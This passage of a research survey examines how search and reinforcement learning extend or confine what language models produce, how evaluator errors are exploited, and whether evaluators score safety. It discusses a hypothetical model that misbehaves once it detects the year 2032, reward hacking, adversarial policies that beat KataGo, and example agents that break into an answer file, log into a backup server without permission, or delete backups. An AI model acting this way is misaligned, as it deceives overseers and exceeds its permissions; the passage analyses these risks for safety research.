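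Training can also make a behaviour so rare that no feasible search would find it. Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a small model never to reveal a password and then fine-tuned it in two ways. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak on new prompts by about 40 orders of magnitude. At a probability of 10^−40, even a billion samples would have a 10^−31 chance of containing the password. When they sampled 8,064 replies from a larger model, it leaked the password in 388 of them before fine-tuning and in none afterwards. For best-of-N, the behaviour was effectively gone on those prompts, but they were of the same kinds that the fine-tuning had used.

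In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) warns that rare failures can become much more common when a model's inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who sampled its answers to today's prompts would measure a p of practically zero, however many samples they drew, even though the model still had the disposition to misbehave. The bound N·p would hold for today's prompts but give no protection in 2032, when p would be high.

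## Whether a language-model proposer confines the search

The confinement claim is that a search can return only what its proposer can generate. It extends the limit on best-of-N sampling to every search. For text, the claim follows almost directly from how the search is set up. Yang and colleagues describe each new state as the old text plus the token the model chose, so everything in the tree came from the model.

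How much the claim rules out depends on what a model "can generate".

### Formal and practical support

A proposer's formal support contains every text to which it gives a probability above zero. For a language model this is nearly every text, because the function that converts its outputs into probabilities never gives a token zero, so formal support hardly confines the search. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even a program picking tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, though not in any feasible number of attempts.

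Practical support is the set of answers likely to appear within a feasible sampling budget. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measures it by drawing n answers to a question and checking whether any is correct, so it grows with the budget. Training can also extend practical support without changing formal support, by making a very improbable answer probable enough to find.

Common sampling settings also shrink formal support. Yue and colleagues sampled with a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and sets the rest to zero. The program can then never produce a text that needs a discarded token, however many samples it draws. This limit applies to tokens, not to meaning, so an unwanted answer phrased in ordinary words can still get through.

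### Five steps with a probability of one in ten

Suppose an answer needs five steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten when the earlier steps are right. It then writes the whole answer once in 100,000 tries on average, so ten complete samples contain the answer about 0.01% of the time, in line with the N·p bound.

A stepwise search can instead use the same 50 generated steps to draw ten candidates for each of five steps, keeping the best before moving to the next. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being right, the right step is among the ten with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the evaluator always picks the right step when it is there, the search completes the answer with probability 0.65⁵, or about 12%.

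| Candidates per step | Generated steps | Stepwise search finds the answer | Complete samples of the same total length contain it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 100 | 52% | 0.02% |
| 44 | 220 | 95% | 0.04% |

Sampling complete answers would take about 1.5 million steps to reach 95%. The N·p bound doesn't limit the stepwise search because the evaluator selects five times. Each selection from w candidates can multiply the probability of a step by up to w, so d selections can multiply the probability of the answer by up to w^d. With w = 10 and d = 5, the maximum factor is 100,000, compared with 10 for best-of-ten.

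Nearly all of this gain depends on the evaluator. If it picked at random, the search would complete the answer once in 100,000 tries, as often as the model alone. If it recognised the right step only 80% of the time, the 12% would fall to 3.8%. A search that kept every branch and checked only finished answers would generate 111,110 steps and contain the answer 29% of the time, not much more than the 20% chance from sampling complete answers with the same total number of steps. The evaluator therefore has to recognise a right step before the answer is finished, which is harder than checking the result. DeepSeek's developers had trouble training a model to do this.

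Stepwise search is also unlikely to find an answer that depends on a step the model hardly ever writes. If each of the five steps had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, ten candidates per step would produce the answer only about once in 125,000 searches. The method is good at reaching answers that are rare because they combine several fairly common steps.

If a model chooses each step of a five-step answer one time in ten, every step can look ordinary, even though the model writes the full answer only one time in 100,000. The probability of the full answer may not distinguish it either. If the model has ten equally likely options at each step, all 100,000 possible answers are equally probable, and this one differs only in its content. For example, it may be the only correct answer or the only harmful one.

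### Whether reinforcement learning widens the range

The example holds the proposer fixed, but training changes it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The model learns only from its own samples. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and training draws eight answers, there is a 0.8% chance that at least one is correct and can be reinforced. This resembles the confinement of a search, except that success on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training takes the model beyond the practical range of the base model, which is the model before this training.

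Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on mathematics with tens or hundreds of attempts. Results for code and visual reasoning were similar. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

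Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, since the mathematics tests check only the final answer. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models solved in a set of school word problems. The base model solved 25 of them and gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one valid chain for 23. Guessing is even less likely to explain the code results, because a guessed program would hardly ever pass all its tests.

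Yue and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that all the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on only two competition problems, with 16 answers each. They did find that one kind of training widened the range of problems a model could solve. A model of similar size trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

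The team that developed ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning, replies that the pattern appears only in domains where the base model was already well trained, and that training can expand a model's reasoning elsewhere. ProRL penalises drift from a reference model but periodically resets that reference, so the model can keep changing. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models and several others question by question, sampling 1,024 to 16,384 answers per question for most models and 256 for OLMo-2, the smallest.

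| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

A question counts as "lost" here if no correct answer turned up, even though the model might still be able to produce one. A question with a success rate near 1/n can move in or out of the solved set by chance. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain the Phi-4 model's 23 losses and 16 gains but not ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains.

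The results partly support the ProRL team. Questions that the base model had not solved made up 3.6% of those the second ProRL model solved outside mathematics, and 0.7% of those it solved within mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model at every budget shown. But outside mathematics, as within it, the second model lost more questions than it gained: it failed 113 that its base model had solved and solved 39 that its base model had not. That base model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison doesn't start from a model that had only been pretrained.

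Which model makes the better proposer can therefore depend on the search budget. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and its base model only 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. Similarly, the AlphaGo policy network that was the weaker player supplied the better priors. All these comparisons assume an evaluator that never misses a correct answer. With a poor evaluator, the trained model's higher success rate per sample could matter more than its narrower range.

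Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, once by imitating worked solutions from outside the model and once by reinforcement learning. Imitation kept or increased coverage, the number of questions solved within 256 attempts, on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model solved more questions than the imitation-trained model with one attempt (41% to 36%) but fewer with 256 (55% to 67%).

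### Getting more from the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, a better sampler might do the same without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to sample complete answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole answer. Setting α > 1 makes probable answers more probable.

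Sharpening the distribution over complete answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model takes first step A with a probability of 40% and B with 60%. A leads to a single answer, while B leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 20%. Sharpening the first choice with α = 2 lowers the probability of A to 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%, because B is the more probable first step. Sharpening complete answers with the same α raises it to 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or 57%, because A leads to the most probable answer.

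No program can add up p^α over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate sampling in proportion to p^α by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. If it samples the rewrite from the base model, it always accepts a more probable version and accepts a less probable one with probability (p_new/p_old)^(α − 1). With α = 4, a version half as probable replaces the old one an eighth of the time. After several revisions, the program adds the next block.

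Karan and Du report that, with one answer per problem, their sampler does about as well as a standard reinforcement-learning method on mathematics, the kind of task that method was trained on, and sometimes better on other tasks. Its samples also stayed more varied, and it succeeded much more often than reinforcement learning when given many attempts. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the sampler uses extra computation for every answer.

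This is evidence that the base model was already capable of much of what reinforcement learning adds on single attempts. The two methods may still find different answers, because equal scores can come from solving different questions. The sampler is also a search that uses the model's own probabilities as its evaluator. It is poorly suited to finding correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, because sharpening makes them even rarer than they are under plain sampling.

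Researchers were still working on both sides of the question in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if a curriculum orders the training. Sampling research has turned to choosing where a program should start rewriting. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide this choice, and a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) cuts the text at decision points.

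The published comparisons cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the largest models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning, follow the same pattern.

### AlphaProof

The claim that a language-model proposer confines the search is hardest to apply to a system whose proposer changes mid-search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves statements in Lean.

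At each state of a proof, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics (short commands that advance the proof) and estimates how many more are needed. The search uses a version of PUCT to choose among these tactics and, like the proof search of Wang and colleagues, samples more tactics at states it visits often. It never commits to a step, so it can return to any earlier state until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts or its budget runs out.

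Lean also supplies parts of a proof that the model doesn't write. A tactic is a program, and one tactic solves systems of linear inequalities. The model only has to write that tactic's name at the right moment, and the tactic constructs the detailed argument. A proof can therefore contain reasoning that the model would have been very unlikely to write out in full, even though the model proposed every command.

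AlphaProof first learned from about 300,000 steps in human proofs. It then trained on about 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics, learning only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations. Earlier versions of the network did not reach that rate even with far more search.

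In AlphaProof, reinforcement learning clearly extended what the system could find within the budgets tested, which seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the starting network had seen few Lean proofs, so it had more left to learn, as the ProRL team would expect. Another is that AlphaProof trains on the results of stepwise searches. In the five-step example, such a search finds an answer about a thousand times more often than ten complete samples do, so training has many more chances to reinforce it. Hubert and colleagues report no experiment that separates these explanations.

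For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the attempt. The language model Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and the system expands this set to hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network tries to prove or disprove the variants along with the original, and learns from each success.

In the five-step example, suppose practice on variants raises the probability of each right step from 10% to 30%. The model then writes the whole answer correctly once in about 400 tries instead of once in 100,000, and a search with ten candidates per step completes it 87% of the time instead of 12%. The search is still confined by the current network, but no longer by the one that started the attempt, so testing that first network would be a poor way to predict what the later ones propose.

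Hubert and colleagues report these solve rates, with computation measured in time on one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

| Average computation per problem | Method | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

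Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more search alone would not. The table doesn't establish this, because the last row uses a thousand times more computation than the longest search. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained 4 to 5 points for every tenfold increase in computation. At that pace, search with 500 TPU days would have solved about 56% of the IMO problems and 53% of the problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Training achieved similar results. The gains from search may well have levelled off before then, but showing that would require running search without training on the same amount of computation.

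At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the third, the hardest in the competition. Gemini's guesses also confined the search, because AlphaProof could not have proved a correct answer missing from the list.

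Training on variants helps only if the network can already prove or disprove some of them, because it learns nothing from failed attempts. Even with this training, AlphaProof solved only 20% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra. The two problems it failed to solve in 2024 were both in combinatorics.

A trained verifier can take Lean's place. *MaxProof* reports that MiniMax's M3 model, using such a verifier and an evolutionary search, passed the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MiniMax had also improved the base model and trained it to refine proofs, so the scores don't show how far the search went beyond what the model would have written on its own.

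## What search does with an evaluator's errors

Trained verifiers and value networks make mistakes. Because a search compares many candidates by their scores, candidates that the evaluator overrates win more often than they should. A longer search can therefore find both better candidates and candidates that the evaluator overrates by more.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a model's answers are all worth exactly 50 points, and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A single score averages 50, but the highest of 10 scores averages 65.4 and the highest of 1,000 averages 82.4, even though the answer with the highest score is still worth 50.

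Every answer here is equally good, so the choice does no harm, but the score misleads anyone who relies on it. A system that acts only on answers scoring above 80, and otherwise asks a person, would act without asking in about 1% of batches of 10 and about 74% of batches of 1,000.

If the true quality of the answers also varies, with the same standard deviation of 10, the winner among 10 scores 71.8 on average and has an average true quality of 60.9. The winner among 1,000 scores 95.8 and has a true quality of 72.9. Half of the winner's excess over the mean score is real because quality and error vary equally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that, for normal errors independent of quality, the real share of the excess is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. With errors of this kind, more samples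 never lower the expected quality.

More samples can lower quality if the evaluator's largest errors fall on bad answers. Suppose it scores ordinary answers correctly but ranks a rare kind of flawed answer, with a true quality of only 20, above everything else. The table gives the expected quality of the answer that best-of-N returns.

| Samples | Flawed answers are 1 in 1,000 | Flawed answers are 1 in 100,000 |
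|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 65 |
| 100 | 70 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 82 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 47 |

In both columns, quality rises and then falls below that of a single sample. The evaluator's mistake determines where a long enough search ends up, and the proposer's rate of flawed answers determines how long it takes to get there. The same arithmetic applies if the scores leave out something people care about, such as safety.

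### Averaging inside a search tree

AlphaGo and its successors judge a move by the average of many evaluations, which reduces this overestimation. If the errors were independent, averaging over 100 visits per move would cut their standard deviation from 10 points to 1. The highest-scoring of ten equally good moves would then be overestimated by an average of 1.5 points instead of 15.4. A move that led because of one overly high evaluation would get more visits, which would bring its average down. Underestimates last longer, because a move whose first evaluation is too low may get few further visits.

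But the same network evaluates every position below a move, and those positions share most of their stones. If a quarter of the error variance is common to all of those positions, more visits cannot bring the standard deviation below 5, and the excess among ten moves stays near 7.7. If the network evaluates a doomed group of stones as safe, the average of a thousand evaluations of that group will be stable but wrong.

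The search also selects by score at every position inside the tree. In a two-player game, it selects high scores for one player and low scores for the opponent, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A search over reasoning steps has no opponent, so every selection favours overestimates.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N to choose answers by the smaller models' scores.

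The gain in true quality over a single sample followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d is the square root of the usual formula for how far best-of-N moves from the proposer, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly errors overtake them. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaks at 19 samples, for example, the gain is gone at about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

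Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. The size of the proposer mattered much less. A proposer with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from the search, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. The gap between the reward model's scores and true quality was also about the same. This suggests that the evaluator determines the point at which more search lowers quality, though the experiment covered only two proposers.

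Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, though they didn't test this explanation separately. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. In place of human judges, they used another reward model from the same family, which may share the other models' mistakes. If it does, quality as people judge it could peak earlier.

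Training the evaluator on more comparisons helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained ten reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each and fitted the peak gain to a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the peak gain as much as increasing M from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion.

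Search can also go wrong when the evaluator's average error is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that in the worst case best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy by at least 0.95 · √(N·ε²/32), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the proposer's answers. With ε = 0.05, this worst-case shortfall is at least 0.08 for 100 samples and 0.27 for 1,000. It grows with N because a reward model with a small average error can still be far off on a few answers, and a larger sample is more likely to include one of them. With the same ε, the reward model could be wrong by 0.29 on 3% of answers, at least one of which would almost certainly appear in 100 samples, or by 0.91 on 0.3% of answers, at least one of which would almost certainly appear in 1,000.

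### Penalties and a tuned N

One remedy is to penalise answers for departing from the proposer's usual behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers do this by subtracting a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the score. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting policy. It made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings, and they did not test a penalty with best-of-N.

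Such a penalty makes the system lose good answers as well as bad ones, because it applies equally to rare answers that exploit the evaluator and rare answers that are brilliant. A strong enough penalty would have kept AlphaGo from playing move 37.

The simplest alternative is to stop at the best N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that tunes N or a similar setting, and reports that it reduces the damage from reward hacking with little computation. The paper also calls the rise and fall in quality inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-N. That can't be true for every evaluator, because quality keeps rising with N when the evaluator's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality.

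The evaluator's scores can't reveal the best N, because they keep rising after true quality has peaked. Finding it requires measuring true quality on at least a sample of answers, and measuring again when the proposer, the evaluator or the kind of prompt changes. A single N for all prompts will be too large for some and too small for others.

### An adversary that beats KataGo

In Go, the evaluator's errors may stay hidden because they concern positions that rarely arise. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to find such positions by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and learned only from its own moves. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

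The adversary sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. An expert player on the research team learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS server. The player won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

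| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but very slowly. With ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost most of its games against the adversary. Part of the improvement may come from the adversary predicting KataGo's moves less accurately as the search grows, because it models KataGo as playing without search.

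Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions, each taken from the last point at which it could have won a game it lost. In ten positions from games against an early version of the adversary, KataGo had played the wrong move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final version of the adversary had trained against longer searches and set deeper traps. In five positions from games against this version, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

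An earlier adversary exploited an error that search can correct. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too soon. The adversary then passed too and won on points. KataGo's value estimate was above 99.5% just before these defeats. The attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits, probably because two passes end the game, so even a short search reaches a position that the rules can score. In the ring attack, by contrast, the mistake becomes obvious only several moves later.

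### Value estimate or prior?

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so its value estimates were badly wrong. The policy was wrong too, since it lost every game without search. As with AlphaGo's answer to move 78, the experiments don't measure how much each error contributed, but the arithmetic of the selection rule gives some indication.

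A low prior on the right move can hardly explain the errors at a billion visits. If the value network had recognised the position after KataGo's wrong move as nearly lost, say with a value of 0.1, the search would have tried even a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after about 660,000 simulations. (This uses the constants of the earlier example, which differ from KataGo's.)

Priors deeper in the tree could still have prevented the search from correcting the value estimates. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came about eight moves after the last chance to win. If each of those moves had a prior of 50%, about one visit in 256 would reach the capture, before any adjustment for value. With priors of 5%, only one in 26 billion would. The value estimates could not make up for such low priors, because they did not reflect any threat from the adversary's moves.

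KataGo therefore probably lost only because its value estimates and its priors were both wrong. Accurate values would have revealed the danger early, and accurate priors would have led the search to the capture despite the bad values. The two faults may have a common source. Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical positions with and without a ring and found that KataGo's activations diverged sharply at one layer, in a part of the network that policy and value share.

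Based on their work with much smaller games, Grupen and colleagues suggest that contradictions between policy and value may explain why KataGo lost these games. But KataGo's policy chose losing moves while its value network predicted a win, so the two agreed and were both wrong. The other fault that Grupen and colleagues found, poor value estimates in positions rarely seen in training, fits KataGo better.

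### Three failed defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tried two other defences: nine rounds of alternately training the adversary and KataGo, and a network with a different architecture, a vision transformer.

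| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

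In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs, because a rule forbids repeating positions. The attack works less well when KataGo searches longer.

The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of its games when that program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Still, training against ring attacks mostly taught the networks to handle the rings they had seen, and they did not generalise reliably to rings that people would see as little different. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks.

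### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

KataGo improved with more search, but in some games a longer search chooses worse moves. Researchers discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, around 1980 in minimax search, which assumes that each side picks its best move at every turn. Suppose all ten of a player's moves lose, and the evaluator has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one. The search will wrongly find a winning move 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), because it selects moves that the evaluator overestimates.

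According to a review summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), minimax pathology is worst when positions have many moves, when neighbouring positions differ in value, and when the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. It is not widespread in real games, though it can occur in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

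Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the effect in MCTS, using artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. In a winning position, one designated move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. They used UCT, the older selection rule without priors, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games for each combination of settings. When γ was 1, longer searches chose worse moves under every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

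The effect can occur even with a perfect evaluator, because MCTS averages the values of the positions it visits. In a game with two moves per position and γ = 1, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. One move later, all the positions below the right move are wins, and so are half of those below the wrong move. This difference in the share of wins halves with each further move, and ten moves down it is about 0.1 percentage points. If the search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to deep levels where the two moves look nearly the same, and small imbalances in the visits can then put the wrong move ahead.

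Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT fails this way if its exploration constant is large enough, but their proof requires an extreme value, about 330 for only 100 simulations. In their experiments, UCT failed with much smaller values. A good prior should help, because it directs visits to plausible moves instead of spreading them evenly, but they did not test PUCT.

Real games may have some of the structure needed for MCTS to get worse with more search. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate critical rates and found values above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions they sampled. But their artificial games keep the rate fixed, whereas it changes during a chess game, and they did not show that more search makes MCTS worse in chess.

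They recommend plotting the accuracy of a program's decisions against its search budget before using the program. If accuracy declines, repeating the measurement with exact evaluations, where a solver or proof checker can supply them, would help identify the cause. If the decline disappears, the evaluator's errors caused it; otherwise, the cause is how the search explores and averages. The gains from ReSCALE's different selection rule suggest that the latter explains the falling accuracy on school mathematics.

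## Whether evaluators in reasoning search measure safety or only task success

An evaluator can score every candidate accurately and still lead a search to a harmful plan, because harm may not affect the score. For example, a proof checker accepts any valid proof, including a proof that an encryption scheme can be broken.

### What the scores cover

| Evaluator | Training label or rule | What lowers the score | What the score usually leaves out |
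|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | A known correct answer | A different final answer | How the system reached the answer |
| Unit tests | Expected outputs of a program | A failed test | Anything the program does that no test covers |
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | An invalid step | What people could do with the result |
| Process reward model | Whether the steps so far are correct | A logical or factual error | Harm done by correct steps |
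| The model's judgement of its own steps | Usually none; a prompt sets the criterion | Whatever the prompt asks about and the model notices | Everything else |
| General reward model | People's preferences between answers | Features that raters disliked | Harm that raters missed or were not asked about |

The last column describes the usual form of each evaluator. A developer can also write a unit test to check that a program opens no network connection, or prompt a model to look for risks, but someone has to think of the harm beforehand.

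Wei and colleagues list typical search configurations for mathematics, code, document retrieval and autonomous agents. The evaluators check reasoning steps, run programs, or combine several measures of success, but none of the four configurations includes a safety score. Agents have the most opportunity to cause harm directly, yet their typical score combines task success, intermediate rewards and the cost of acting.

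### Process reward models

Lightman and colleagues (2023) began the large-scale labelling of reasoning steps with PRM800K, a dataset that labels individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they showed that such labels can be highly effective for training models to reason about mathematics.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels a step wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Once a solution contains a wrong step, every continuation also counts as wrong, since later steps build on the error.

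This definition does not include harm. Suppose an agent reasons that the backup server uses the same password as the main one, so it can log in there without permission. If the premise is true, the conclusion follows, and a perfect process reward model would find no error.

Current process reward models also make many mistakes at the task they were trained for. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. One cause is that even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first mistake, so the training data has more correct steps than incorrect ones. On ProcessBench, a test in which experts marked the earliest error in each solution, several process reward models generalised poorly to harder problems, according to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*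 (2026).

A process reward model may even favour competent harmful reasoning. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences that language models write while reasoning about harmful requests into 16 categories. The categories for carrying out the harm include breaking the task into steps, supplying technical knowledge, checking instructions for accuracy and getting around an obstacle. A good process reward model should score the equivalent steps highly in a mathematics solution.

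Kakkar and colleagues tested safety monitors, not process reward models trained on mathematics, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by scoring the sentences in the dataset with one of these reward models and comparing the scores of the harmful sentences with those of the rest.

### A score that ignores harm

As the best-of-N calculations showed, selecting answers by a score unrelated to a behaviour leaves the rate of that behaviour unchanged. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) reports results that roughly fit this. One method it tests chooses each token partly by a reward model's estimate of helpfulness. With Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, the method raised average helpfulness from 6.15 to 6.74 and changed the share of safe answers only from 29.5% to 28.2%. With Beaver-7B, which has had safety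 training, the share of safe answers rose from 75.9% to 78.5%.

This neutrality disappears when causing harm is an effective way to do the task. If an answer checker checks only the final answer, a system that breaks into the file of correct answers gets a perfect score. That score is correct by the checker's criterion, but a long enough search will favour the break-in over an honest attempt that fails. As in the earlier example with two proposers and two evaluators, the evaluator then amplifies the behaviour, although nobody designed it to reward harm.

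### Weighted sum or veto

A developer can add safety to the evaluator as one term in a total score, or as a veto that removes a candidate regardless of its other scores. Reasoning search systems already combine several scores. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, which uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a score for steps and a score for outcomes. All three measure task success, but a safety score could be a fourth term.

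Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill, and the search compares three plans. One evaluator correctly estimates the monthly saving in thousands of dollars, and another rates safety from 0 to 1. The weighted sum adds ten times the safety score to the saving. The veto rejects any plan with a safety score below 0.5, and the search then picks the remaining plan with the largest saving.

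| Plan | Saving | Safety | Weighted sum | With a veto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Compress old logs | 4 | 0.95 | 13.5 | Allowed |
| Move archives to cheaper storage | 7 | 0.90 | 16 | Chosen |
| Delete the only backups | 20 | 0.10 | 21 | Rejected |

The weighted sum selects the plan to delete the backups, because the 13 points it gains from extra savings outweigh the 8 it loses on safety. If the developer doubled the weight on safety to 20, moving the archives would win by 25 to 22. But if deleting the backups saved $40,000, that plan would score 42 and win again. When the task score has no upper limit, a high enough score can outweigh any fixed weight on safety, and a longer search is more likely to find a plan with such a score.

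### InferenceGuard

Ji and colleagues compared the two approaches on language-model answers. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget of 10. As the language model writes in blocks of 32 tokens, a separate cost model estimates how harmful the text is, and InferenceGuard subtracts this estimate from the budget. An answer that uses up its budget receives a penalty large enough to rank it below any answer still within budget.

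To isolate the veto's effect, they also added it to ordinary best-of-N and beam search and compared these with versions that used a weighted sum. The table shows the percentage of answers within the safety budget, then average helpfulness.

| Model and search | Weighted sum | Veto |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpaca, best of 200 | 54.2%, 5.25 | 60.1%, 7.51 |
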